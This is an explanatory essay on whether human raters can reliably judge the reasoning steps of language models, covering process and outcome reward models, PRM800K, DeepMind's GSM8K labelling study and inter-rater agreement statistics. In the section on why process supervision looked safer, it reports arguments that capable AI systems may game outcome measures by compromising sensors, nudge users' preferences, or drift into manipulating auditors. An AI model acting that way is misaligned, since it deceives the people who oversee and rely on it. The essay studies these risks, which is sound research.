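# Can human raters reliably reward good reasoning rather than good-sounding conclusions?

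## What it means to reward reasoning

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it is given. That training alone does not make a good assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model that was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", supplied George W. Bush's name, and then continued with state governors, executive orders and plant breeders' rights. Developers therefore train their models in further stages, in one of which people read and judge what the model writes. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known through ChatGPT.

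People can judge a model's answer or how the model reached it. Many current models write out a chain of steps before they answer, and developers can pay people to rate each step. This assumes that the raters can tell a sound step from an unsound one, and that a welcome conclusion or a confident tone will not sway them.

### From a verdict to a training signal

The people who do this work are *raters* (companies also call them labelers, annotators or evaluators). Training requires scores for a huge number of outputs, and raters are slow and expensive, so developers use a second model in their place. This *reward model* learns from a limited number of human verdicts to predict how a rater would judge an output, and then produces scores without further human help. Lambert divides the procedure into three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences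 and fit a reward model to them, and then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

Raters often compare outputs and give no marks at all, since one person's seven out of ten is another's five. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to show a person two outputs for the same prompt and ask which is better. The reward model assigns each output a number r, and training adjusts the numbers to fit the raters' choices, on the assumption that

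P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The penalty for each recorded choice is −log P, where P is the probability that the reward model gives to the output the rater chose. The penalty is 0.13 if the model scores that output 2 higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 lower.

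The formula does not include raters' reasons, so the scores will come to track whichever quality leads raters to pick a reply, whether that is better argument or greater length.

Developers can use the finished reward model to pick the highest-scoring of a hundred solutions written by a language model, or to adjust the language model so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues write in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) that the resulting system is "only as reliable as the reward model itself" in either case. The reward model may average out individual raters' slips, but it learns the mistakes that all the raters make.

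### Outcome and process supervision

Here is a sum of the kind found in a school exercise book. A baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each, sells 15 of the rolls and packs the rest in bags of 3. How many bags does the baker fill? Suppose a model writes:

1. 6 × 8 = 46, so the baker has 46 rolls.
2. 46 − 15 = 33, so 33 rolls remain.
3. 33 ÷ 3 = 11, so the baker fills 11 bags.

The answer, 33, is right because two errors cancel. The first step gives 6 × 8 as 46 instead of 48, and the second gives 46 − 15 as 33 instead of 31.

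*Outcome supervision* gives feedback only on the final answer. A human or automatic marker compares the 11 with the answer key and passes the solution. Under *process supervision*, a rater gives each step of the working a verdict, called a *step label*, and in this example the first two steps fail. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the outcome reward as a single 1 or 0 for the answer and the process reward as a sum, r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T, with one term for each of the T steps.

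Each kind of feedback trains its own kind of reward model. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) learns to predict whether a solution ends in the right answer. In the set-up that Lambert treats as standard, every token (a word or a piece of one) gets the same label as the final answer, so a wrong step such as "6 × 8 = 46" is labeled correct if the final answer is right. A *process reward model* (PRM) learns from step labels and gives each step its own probability of being correct. Lightman and colleagues multiply these probabilities to score a whole solution. If the baker's three steps received 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the solution would score 0.009 and rank very low. Multiplying also lowers the scores of long solutions, so twenty steps at 0.98 each give only 0.67.

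Cancelling errors do occur in practice. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) give an example of what they call a *trace error*, meaning at least one wrong step in a solution whose final answer is right. Their model was asked how many face masks a man uses in two days, and it reached the correct answer, 12, by stating that "there are 2 days in a day". Such cases are common on hard problems. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) cite a benchmark of olympiad-level mathematics on which 51.8% of the solutions with correct answers contained invalid reasoning.

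Outcome supervision is cheaper than process supervision because a program can compare answers with a key, but a failing mark on a forty-step solution doesn't show which step went wrong. Process labels do show this, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that they are harder to collect and that models exploit them more easily when the developer has specified them badly.

The industry has mostly chosen the cheaper method, which is to reward outcomes rather than reasoning. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that outcome reward models still dominated conventional training. Lambert describes how, after the first successful reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, developers everywhere gave priority to training on problems with checkable answers, where a verification program replaces the reward model. That works where somebody can write the program.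 Legal arguments and research plans have no answer key, so somebody has to read the reasoning to judge them.

### Validity, progress and faithfulness

"Good reasoning" can mean that each step is valid, that the steps make progress, or that the text reflects the process that produced the answer, and reasoning can have one of these qualities but lack another.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines a valid step as one that is "locally correct under the rules of a given problem domain". It also requires the steps to be consistent with one another and with the conclusion. The baker's first two steps both fail.

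A step can be valid without making progress toward the answer. For example, "8 + 6 = 14" is correct but doesn't help find the number of bags. Lee and Hockenmaier call this kind of progress *utility* and treat it as independent of validity. They find two definitions of it in the literature: a step has utility if it belongs to a correct solution, or if it raises the chance of reaching the right answer from that point on. By the second definition, the baker's faulty subtraction has fairly high utility, since a model that has written down 33 needs only one easy division to reach 11. Lightman and colleagues used both validity and progress in their labels. They labeled a step positive only if it was correct and advanced the solution, and neutral if it was correct but didn't advance it.

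Written reasoning is *faithful*, as the term is used here, when it reflects what the model relied on to reach its answer. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that some researchers instead use the word for consistency between a text and its sources. If the baker's problem was in its training data, a model might recall the answer, 11, and then write a derivation that is valid and purposeful at every step but played no part in producing the answer. Conversely, if a model really did multiply 6 by 8 and get 46, the line showing that step is faithful despite the error.

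A rater can in principle check a step's validity from the page, for example by redoing a multiplication. A rater who understands where the solution has to go can also check whether a step makes progress, although people disagree about which steps count. Lee and Hockenmaier mention two sets of annotations for the same science questions, only one of which treats the step "A part of something is present in that something" as necessary.

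Raters cannot tell by reading a solution whether its written steps are faithful to how the model reached its answer. Uesato and colleagues explained that most of the computation happens inside the network, and the written steps need not represent it. Nwadike and colleagues propose changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes, but this test requires access to the model. The baker's solution does contain a hint that a tidier one would not, since a calculation that started from 46 should have produced 31, and the 33 may therefore have come from somewhere else.

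### Why supervising process looked safer

Stuhlmüller and Byun made the safety case for process supervision in *Supervise process, not outcomes*, a 2022 essay from their research organisation, Ought. They argue that nobody knows how to specify an objective such as "cause no side effects that we would dislike if we understood them", so developers train on stand-ins that do not fully separate "things seem good" from "things are good". The difference hardly matters with a weak system, but a very capable one will eventually find cases where it is easier to raise the measurement than to do the job. If compromising sensors or corrupting institutions raises the measurement, training will favour doing so.

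Ought's alternative resembles ordinary engineering. Astronomers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work before seeing any results because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them. Ought wanted people to trust AI systems in the same way, through "human-understandable task decompositions, with direct supervision of reasoning steps". If nobody trains on an outcome measure, the system has none to game. The approach would also apply to tasks whose outcomes are known only decades later, or never, such as long-range forecasting and policy.

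Uesato and colleagues argue more specifically that an assistant trained on its users' overall satisfaction gains by nudging them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If raters judge each action by itself, an action gets no credit for a later shift in users' preferences, so training does not encourage the nudging. They also caution that mathematics is a mild test, because a wrong step there usually makes the answer wrong, whereas in other work bad conduct can improve the result. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) claims an alignment benefit for the method because it directly trains a model to produce reasoning "endorsed by humans".

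All of this depends on people being able to judge the process. Ought identified the fundamental problem as reducing long tasks to short, independently meaningful ones. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip layout, where raters can score a layout by measuring its power consumption and area, but need detailed expert knowledge to judge the moves that led to it. Where raters lack that knowledge, the gap between seeming good and being good reappears in individual steps.

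*Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, a later post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, raises a different objection. It argues that the term conflates the plan to audit the steps a system prints with the hope that those steps are the only process that matters. The post also expects the auditors' approval to gradually turn helpful explanations into manipulation wherever the auditors cannot check for themselves, but considers this much less bad than a system that tries to escape its controls.

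The objection applies more strongly to today's practice than to the original proposal. Ought had in mind systems built from small parts with known roles. Today's practice is to label the steps in the output of one very large network, which doesn't make the inside of that network any easier to understand.

### Measuring agreement

An obvious way to test whether people can judge steps is to have two raters judge the same steps and see whether they agree. *Percent agreement* is the share of steps on which they give the same verdict. In an invented example, 100 steps contain five errors, of which rater A catches three and rater B catches the other two.

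| | B: correct | B: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: correct** | 95 | 2 | 97 |
| **A: wrong** | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | 98 | 2 | 100 |

The raters agree on 95% of the steps, and they have not agreed on a single error.

*Kappa* corrects for the agreement that chance alone would bring:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if both raters assigned their verdicts at random while keeping their own totals of each verdict. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. In the table, p_o is 0.95. By chance, both raters would say "correct" on 0.97 × 0.98 of the steps and "wrong" on 0.03 × 0.02 of them, so p_e is 0.951. Kappa is therefore about −0.02, slightly below chance level.

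Suppose 95 of 100 reasoning steps are sound and five contain errors. A rater who marks every step "correct" without reading will agree on 95% of the steps with a colleague who finds all five errors, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, will be 0. If half the steps had been wrong, 95% agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.9.

Kappa has critics too. *Measuring agreement among several raters* describes a "kappa paradox", in which kappa is low or even negative although observed agreement is high, and *High Agreement and High Prevalence* found that the effect becomes evident once one category covers more than 60% of the items. Step labels easily exceed that share. In PRM800K, OpenAI's public collection of them, 73% of the steps are correct. The second paper favours a statistic called AC1, which hardly changes when one category dominates. *Observer agreement paradoxes in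 2x2 tables* likewise reports AC1 values close to the raw agreement in a table where all the agreement falls in one cell. For the table above, AC1 would be about 0.95. That value is not reassuring if the raters' job is to find errors, and for step labels a low kappa looks more like a sign of a real problem than a paradox. The full table is more informative than any of the three numbers.

Even a high kappa shows only *reliability*, meaning that different raters return the same verdict. It does not show *validity*, used here for a property of a measurement rather than of an argument, which means that the verdict captures what it is supposed to capture. Suppose two hurried raters have the answer key and, without reading the reasoning, pass every step of a solution that ends in the right number and fail every step of one that does not. Their kappa is 1, even though both approve 6 × 8 = 46 when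 it appears in a solution with the right final answer. To catch this, researchers mix in steps that they or other experts have already judged, and compare the raters' verdicts with those judgments, called *gold labels*. A faulty step that a rater accepts is a *false positive*, and when two raters accept the same one, it counts toward their agreement.

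## How raters label the steps of mathematical solutions

In 2022 DeepMind paid people to check model-written mathematics line by line, and a year later OpenAI did the same on a much larger scale. Both wanted to know whether training on step labels produces better reward models than training on answer keys. They asked their raters different questions and showed them different material, so their labels mean slightly different things.

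### The first major mistake

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind worked with GSM8K, a public collection of grade-school word problems like the baker's. They used only this collection partly because checking reasoning in any other subject would have meant recruiting people who knew that subject. They trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on human-written solutions, selected the problems where its most common answer was wrong, and gave raters three of its solutions to each problem.

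A rater saw the problem, the reference solution from GSM8K and the model's solution, and marked the first step in the model's solution that contained a "major mistake", if there was one. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, or if the model could no longer reach the correct solution "without undoing that step". The second condition covers a step that states nothing false but commits the solution to a plan that cannot work.

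The researchers used this single mark to label every step. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and everything after it counted as incorrect. In the baker's solution, a rater would mark "6 × 8 = 46", so all three steps would count as incorrect. Even 33 ÷ 3 = 11, which is correct arithmetic, would be labeled incorrect, because each label records whether the solution is still sound at that point.

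Only 21 of 91 applicants passed the qualifying test. It used solutions on which three of the researchers agreed about the first major mistake, and applicants had to find that mistake in at least three out of four. The researchers then gave a fifth of the training problems to two raters each and discarded the work of anyone who agreed with the other rater less than 75% of the time. Four of the 21 fell below that threshold, and inspection showed that they were usually the ones in error. The researchers also removed problems that raters had flagged as ambiguous. Altogether, they discarded about 20% of the data and kept 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels.

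At first, the researchers also asked raters to write a corrected version of the faulty step. Raters often stuck to the reference solution even when the model had begun a different, valid approach. The researchers also could not easily measure agreement on free-form corrections, so they dropped the request.

Even the raters who passed made odd decisions. Uesato and colleagues print five randomly chosen solutions that raters had recorded as trace errors. In one, the rater had marked a blank line before the final answer as the first wrong step, although the researchers considered the solution correct.

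### What the 2022 labels achieved

The table gives the main results. "Most common answer" means the system took the answer that came up most often in 96 attempts. In the other rows, it used a reward model's scores to decide between the attempts. The trace error column covers only problems where the final answer was right.

| How the model learned | How the system chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Trace errors |
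|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human-written solutions, then reinforcement learning against the ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then reinforcement learning against the PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

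Process and outcome supervision produced about equally accurate final answers. The first two rows differ by only 1.2 percentage points, even though a final answer is a few tokens long and a worked solution is hundreds. The models differed much more in their reasoning. A model rewarded only for its final answers made a reasoning error in about a fifth of the solutions that reached the correct answer, nearly twice as often as a model trained to imitate human solutions.

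Uesato and colleagues summarise their work as cutting trace error from 14.0% to 3.4%, but the two figures come from different systems, not from one system before and after adding step labels. The 14.0% is from PaLM-540B, an earlier and larger model from another group, and the 3.4% is from a system whose reward model learned only from final answers. The reward model that learned from raters' step labels did no better, at 3.5% or 3.8%.

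The outcome reward model's verdicts matched the human labels on 85% of steps, but matched only 77% of the answer-based labels it was trained on. The researchers suspect this is because a model can learn to recognize a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer internally and compare it with the solution's. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics.

The trace error figures are also imprecise. Two raters checked 200 correct-answer solutions from each model, and the table gives the average of their two error rates. For the best model, the rate is 6.8% if an error counts when either rater marked it and 0% if both had to, so the raters did not agree on a single faulty solution. The differences between 3.4%, 3.5% and 3.8% are therefore too small to be meaningful. The gap between those figures and the 19.8% at the top of the table is more reliable, since that model's rate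 was still 7.9% when both raters had to mark the error.

### Positive, neutral and negative

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder problems, taken from a collection of high-school competition problems called MATH, and a stronger model, a version of GPT-4 that they had trained to write one step per line. They showed raters the correct final answer, because they thought it could help raters sort out their own misunderstandings, but withheld the reference solution to avoid biasing them towards one route.

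Raters labelled each step of a solution positive, neutral or negative. Lightman and colleagues define the neutral label in two ways. In the body of the paper, it is for ambiguous steps, which might be "subtly misleading" or poor suggestions that are still technically valid. In the appendix, a neutral step is correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify, but makes no progress towards the solution. A step that fails any of these four requirements is negative. The definitions conflict over a subtly misleading step, which is neutral under the first but negative under the second, because a rater could hardly call it reasonable and appropriate.

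OpenAI published its raters' instructions, which mostly follow the appendix. In them, the three labels are "great", "okay" and "bad". An okay step is something a person might well say but that adds nothing, such as repeating the problem or saying "Great job!"

A great step must be correct, and a rater should be able to confirm it within about 30 seconds. If checking it would take pencil and paper, the step is bad because the model hasn't explained it well enough, so many true statements get a negative label. Under the instructions, raters should also label a sensible attempt great even if it turns out to be the wrong direction, so that the model learns to recover from false starts. The appendix, however, reserves the positive label for steps that advance the solution.

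Some labels depend on taste. Suppose the problem asks for the last digit of 2^10000 and the model works through the powers of 2 one at a time. The first few lines are "great" because they reveal a pattern, but at some point the model is stalling and the lines become only "okay". The instructions allow a rater to switch from "great" to "okay" anywhere from 2^6 to 2^10, so two careful raters can disagree about several lines without either having made a mistake.

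The instructions also give an example of an omission. A model solving x² + x = 0 rewrites it as x(x + 1) = 0, states that it can divide by x if x is not 0, and concludes that x = −1, which omits the solution x = 0. No statement before the conclusion is false, so the rater should label the division great or perhaps okay and fail only the final answer, one step after the reasoning went wrong.

The 30-second rule makes the job manageable and probably makes raters more consistent. It also trains the reward model to favour reasoning that is quick to check. That preference is reasonable for a model that explains school mathematics, but the same rule would penalise a correct argument that takes ten minutes to check.

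Researchers who reuse the data have had to choose one meaning for the neutral label. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) treats neutral steps as free of errors but not optimal. This fits the appendix and the instructions, but it means that any steps raters marked neutral because they found them misleading count as error-free.

### Convincing wrong answers

OpenAI collected its labels in two phases. In the first, the model proposed several versions of each next step and a rater judged them all. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive step. If every proposal was negative, the rater could write a step instead. But solutions often "got stuck in endless sequences of neutral steps", and raters spent much of their time supervising long, dull solutions. This phase produced about 40,000 labels, 5% of the final collection.

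In the second phase, the model wrote whole solutions in advance, and raters worked through each one until they reached a negative step. The researchers also began selecting which solutions raters saw. In each of ten rounds, they generated many solutions to every problem, scored them with their best process reward model so far, and sent raters the highest-scoring ones that ended in a wrong answer, which they called *convincing wrong-answer solutions*. Each of these contains at least one faulty step that the reward model overlooked, so the rater's label corrects a known weakness. The researchers retrained the reward model after each round.

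Lightman and colleagues estimate that each label is 2.6 times as useful when solutions are selected this way rather than at random. They could not afford to test this with people, so the estimate comes from a simulation in which their largest reward model supplied the labels.

The selection made the raters' task easier. In the first phase 85.1% of solutions ended in the right answer, but in the second only 13.2% did. A rater who compared a solution's final answer with the correct one could usually tell that the solution contained an error, and then only had to find it. The selection also left the dataset with few solutions that reach the correct answer through bad reasoning, which can't be detected by checking answers alone.

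Raters first took a screening test of 30 solutions in which the researchers had marked the steps a rater could reasonably call incorrect. To pass, they had to agree with these gold labels at least 75% of the time, which is not an especially high bar. In every later round, the researchers mixed in 10 to 20 more such problems, removed raters whose quality had dropped too far, and used the common mistakes to write teaching material.

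The raters supplied 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. The researchers excluded quality-control items from the training data, along with any labels where the rater could not complete the task. PRM800K is named for the roughly 800,000 labels that remained, which cover 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Unlike DeepMind, the researchers did not filter the data by agreement between raters.

### Why labelling stops at the first error

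Both teams asked raters to label steps only up to the first mistake. Lightman and colleagues give two reasons. First, the rule simplifies the comparison with outcome supervision, because both methods then give the same information about a correct solution, and for an incorrect one the step labels add only the location of the first mistake. Second, it keeps labeling costs down, because a rater without an answer key has to find a mistake anyway to mark a solution wrong, and can stop there.

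In one problem from PRM800K, the task is to find the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20. The model restates the task in its first step and proposes factorising both numbers in its second. The rater marked both steps neutral, although the reference solution uses the method proposed in the second. In the third step, the model writes 200,000 as 2^5 × 10^4, which equals 320,000. The rater marked this step negative, judged four alternative versions of it, and finished in under five minutes.

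The model's solution continues for another thirteen steps, none of which has a label. Eleven of these factorise 20! and explain how to combine the two factorisations, and all eleven are correct. Only the last two use the faulty third step.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defends the rule on principle, arguing that the steps after an error inherit it, so none of them is clearly correct by itself. On this view, a label should describe the whole solution up to a given point, as DeepMind's labels did. The argument is convincing where each step builds on the one before, but less convincing for the factorisation of 20!, which does not depend on 200,000.

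Newer models' solutions are harder to label because these models often go back and correct their mistakes. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, point out that correct and incorrect steps can alternate in these solutions. If raters stop at the first error, the reward model gets no examples of recovery, and if they mark every later step wrong, training penalises recovery. Yang and colleagues therefore label whether a step carries an earlier error forward or ends it. They used a language model to judge the 1.7 million samples they needed.

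### From step labels to one score

A reward model that has learned from PRM800K predicts three probabilities for each step, one per label. To choose between solutions, developers have to boil these down to a single number. Lightman and colleagues first add the positive and neutral probabilities, which gives the chance that the step is acceptable, and then multiply the results. Here is an invented solution with four steps:

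| Step | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

The solution scores 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.96 = 0.63. The doubtful third step accounts for most of the reduction. If neutral counted as a failure, the score would be 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.55 × 0.92 = 0.27, and the harmless first step would lower it nearly as much as the third.

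A second solution to the same problem has eight steps that score 0.94 each. None of them is weak, but the product of their scores is 0.61, so the solution ranks below the first. If the developer instead scored each solution by its worst step, the longer one would rank higher, at 0.94 to 0.70. The geometric mean, which corrects for length by taking the nth root of the product of n scores, would also rank it higher, at 0.94 to 0.89.

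Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying the step scores creates a slight bias against solutions with more steps, but they found that it made little difference to their results. They solved 78.2% of the test problems by multiplying the scores and 77.6% by using only the lowest step score. When they treated neutral labels as negative, the figures were 77.4% and 77.8%.

But those percentages count only final answers, and two rules can do equally well on answers while preferring different reasoning. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) compared the product with the geometric mean on 500 MATH problems, using step scores from a reward model by the Chinese developer Qwen. The rules got 372 and 369 answers right but picked different solutions on 216 problems. Zheng also deleted a step from one solution in each pool of 32 and checked whether the top choice changed. It changed more often under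 the product, by an average of 9.6 percentage points across seven scoring models and two sets of problems. With the Qwen model, the gap was only one or two points and may be due to chance.

### What the 2023 results measured

OpenAI's main test used 500 MATH problems that it had kept out of training. GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, the reward model picked one, and a program checked its final answer. The researchers also used questions from recent American Advanced Placement (AP) exams and AMC mathematics competitions, with 100 solutions per question. The table shows the share of problems solved, with the MATH results taken from the conference paper by Lightman and colleagues.

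| Problems | Number | Most common answer | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 500 | 69.6% | 72.4% | 78.2% |
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All exams | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The process reward model scored highest on every exam, including chemistry and physics, for which it had no step labels. But the exam sets are small, and in calculus it beat choosing the most common answer by three questions.

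The two reward models had also learned from different data. The outcome model trained on about ten times as many solutions, and these were random, while the process model's were selected for being convincing. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled comparison, training smaller models on the same solutions. Process supervision did better at every dataset size. Their largest reward model again supplied the labels in place of human raters, so this experiment isolates the value of step labels but doesn't test the raters.

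OpenAI's 2023 results cannot be compared with DeepMind's trace error figures, because OpenAI did not report how many of the chosen solutions contained a wrong step. The experiments were also narrower than OpenAI's claim that the method trains a model to reason in ways people endorse. The researchers trained reward models to choose between finished solutions, but deliberately did not use them to train the model that wrote the solutions.

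Final answers on these problems soon stopped being informative. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a Qwen model with only 7 billion parameters solved 96.7% of GSM8K and 87.1% of MATH by majority vote over eight attempts, without any reward model. These scores are well above those of the best systems of 2022 and 2023.

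Zhang and colleagues then tested reward models in both ways. One was trained on PRM800K's human labels, and another on a dataset three times the size with automatic step labels. At picking the best of eight solutions, the model with human labels did slightly worse, averaging 64.9% correct against 65.9%, and both did worse than majority vote, at 66.2%. But it was better at locating the first wrong step, scoring 56.5 against 40.1 on a scale that combines finding errors in faulty solutions with passing sound ones. So the human labels had made the model better at judging steps, which counting correct final answers did not show.

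The reward model trained on PRM800K still missed many errors in solutions to hard problems. On the most difficult of the four problem sets, it accepted about 86% of the correct solutions but located the first error in only 29.8% of the faulty ones. This may be partly because the model was small, rather than because of the labels.

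## How far raters agree about mathematical steps and proofs

Uesato and colleagues print a range beside each of DeepMind's trace error rates. The low end is the share of solutions in which both raters found a wrong step, and the high end is the share in which at least one did. These two numbers are enough to work out how well the raters agreed.

For the model rewarded only for right answers, the range is 7.9% to 31.7%. So in 31.7 − 7.9 = 23.8% of the solutions one rater found an error and the other did not, and they agreed on the remaining 76.2%. Suppose each rater flagged 19.8% of the solutions, the midpoint of the range. By chance alone, both would flag 0.198² = 3.9% of them and both would pass 0.802² = 64.3%, so p_e is 0.682 and

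κ = (0.762 − 0.682) / (1 − 0.682) = 0.25.

The paper does not print this value, but the same arithmetic works for every model in it. Here are three of them:

| Model | Both flagged | At least one flagged | Agreement | Chance agreement | Derived kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | 7.9% | 31.7% | 76.2% | 68.2% | 0.25 |
| Human-written solutions | 4.8% | 18.0% | 86.8% | 79.8% | 0.35 |
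| Best model | 0.0% | 6.8% | 93.2% | 93.4% | −0.04 |

The three kappas depend little on the assumption that both raters flagged equally often. If one rater had made all the extra flags, the kappas would be 0.31, 0.37 and 0.

With a kappa of 0.25, the two raters flagged the same solution twice as often as they would have by guessing. But when one rater flagged a solution from the first model, the other passed it 60% of the time. That model's trace error rate therefore depends heavily on whether one counts the errors either rater found or only those both found.

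The last row is much less informative, because 6.8% of the model's 200 solutions is only about 14. If each rater had flagged seven solutions, with just two in common, kappa would have been 0.26 instead of −0.04. So the negative value is no evidence that the raters did worse on the best model. Across all ten models the raters checked, the derived values range from −0.04 to 0.44.

Uesato and colleagues report overall agreement of 92% (kappa 0.915) when raters looked for the first wrong step in the training solutions, and 87% (kappa 0.34) when they judged whether a solution with a right final answer was sound throughout. The 92% slightly overstates agreement, because the researchers had already removed the raters who disagreed most on those same solutions.

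The researchers attribute the drop to the material, since a solution with a wrong answer often contains one clear-cut mistake, while a faulty step behind a right answer can be subtle. That is plausible, but part of the drop comes from differences in chance agreement. Raters who choose among many steps seldom agree by chance, while raters who give yes-or-no verdicts on mostly sound solutions do so about 80% of the time. Either way, DeepMind's raters agreed most where a wrong answer often revealed the problem, and least on errors that they could catch only by reading the reasoning.

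### The 75% in PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues report no rate of agreement between raters for OpenAI's much larger collection. The 75% in their paper was the pass mark for a screening test, which compared applicants' labels with gold labels, not with each other's. It is easy to confuse with DeepMind's 75%, which was the threshold of agreement between raters for keeping their work.

We also can't use the pass mark to infer how often OpenAI's raters agreed with each other. Two raters who each match the gold label on exactly 75% of a set of yes-or-no verdicts will agree with each other 100% of the time if they make the same mistakes, 62.5% (0.75² + 0.25²) if their mistakes are independent, and 50% if they never err on the same item. OpenAI's raters may have done far better than the minimum, but the published figures don't show whether two of them would have given the same step the same label.

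### Experts looking for the first error

Researchers at Alibaba's Qwen team gave the same task to people with doctoral-level mathematics. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), they collected 3,400 solutions by twelve openly available models to problems from four datasets, ranging from GSM8K's grade-school problems to olympiad problems. Each expert had to identify the earliest wrong step or mark the whole solution correct.

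At first, even these experts were slower and less accurate when they were unsure how to approach a problem, although they did not have to solve it themselves. The researchers then gave them reference solutions but told them to still check the model's work step by step.

Three experts judged each solution. If they disagreed, the researchers added a fourth and, if needed, a fifth, and kept the solution once three experts had given the same verdict. They discarded about 30% of the solutions, nearly all because no three of the five experts agreed.

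The table shows how often the first three experts agreed on the solutions that survived, and how many of the solutions with right answers contained a wrong step.

| Problems | Right answers with a wrong step | First three agreed, faulty solutions | First three agreed, sound solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5% | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (high-school competitions) | 18.8% | 59.4% | 91.9% |
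| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 51.8% | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Agreement falls with each increase in difficulty, for both faulty and sound solutions. This is partly because solutions to harder problems are longer. Faulty solutions average 5.3 steps in GSM8K and 8.6 in Omni-MATH, which gives experts more places to disagree. Agreement is also strictly defined, so two experts who both reject a solution but point to neighbouring steps count as disagreeing.

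The table overstates how often the experts agreed, because it leaves out the discarded solutions. Across the four collections, the first three experts all agreed on about 66% of the solutions that Zheng and colleagues kept. When the discarded 30%, on which the first three had not agreed, are included, the share falls to about 46%, even though the experts were qualified mathematicians and had the reference solution.

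*ProcessBench* is intended for testing reward models, but it contains only solutions on which three experts eventually agreed, so it doesn't test how a model handles arguments that divide experts. The 51.8% in the table likewise describes only solutions that experts could agree on.

The share of solutions that researchers discard depends on their agreement rule as much as on their raters. *LSR-Ben* (2026) also used three annotators to find the first wrong step in solutions to science and logic problems, but it accepted a verdict when two agreed and discarded only about 15% of solutions. Depending on the subject, 7.9% to 28.0% of the solutions it kept had a dissenting annotator.

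### Marking whole proofs

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) has the largest collection of human verdicts on model-written proofs among these studies. Thirteen judges marked 5,062 proofs as correct or incorrect. All the judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of their country's selection for it. Their guidelines defined how many omissions a correct proof may contain, and they could abstain from judging a proof that was too convoluted or outside their expertise.

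Two judges marked about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of these. DeepMind's raters agreed almost as often, at 87%, but much more of their agreement could be due to chance. Since 43% of the proofs in the corpus are correct, two judges who marked at random would agree only about half the time. If the proofs marked twice resemble the rest, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.80, compared with 0.34 for DeepMind's raters.

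Dekoninck and colleagues also estimate how often a single judge is wrong. Two judges agree on a yes-or-no question when both are right or both are wrong. If each errs independently with probability p, they agree with probability (1 − p)² + p², which equals 0.904 when p is about 5%.

The estimate assumes that the judges make errors independently. A judge's average error rate is half the disagreement rate, 4.8%, plus the share of proofs that both judges get wrong. If their errors are independent, that share is about 0.3%. But two former olympiad contestants may well miss the same subtle gap. If both judges accepted the same bad proof in 5% of cases, the true error rate would be nearly 10%, and the agreement rate would still be 90.4%.

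In *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), two experts marked every solution that eleven models wrote to the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, using the usual scale from 0 to 7 points. The competition publishes no marking scheme, so the researchers wrote one for each problem and held a trial run on earlier problems to clear up misunderstandings. The models of early 2025 scored close to zero on four of the six problems. Hopeless solutions are easy to mark, so this set of solutions is a weak test of the markers.

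Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, built a harder test from the same problems. They planted errors in correct solutions, such as an unjustified lemma, that should lower the score by a chosen number of points. Two experts then marked the 48 altered solutions. Their scores were identical for 58% of the solutions, within one point for 85%, and within two points for 94%.

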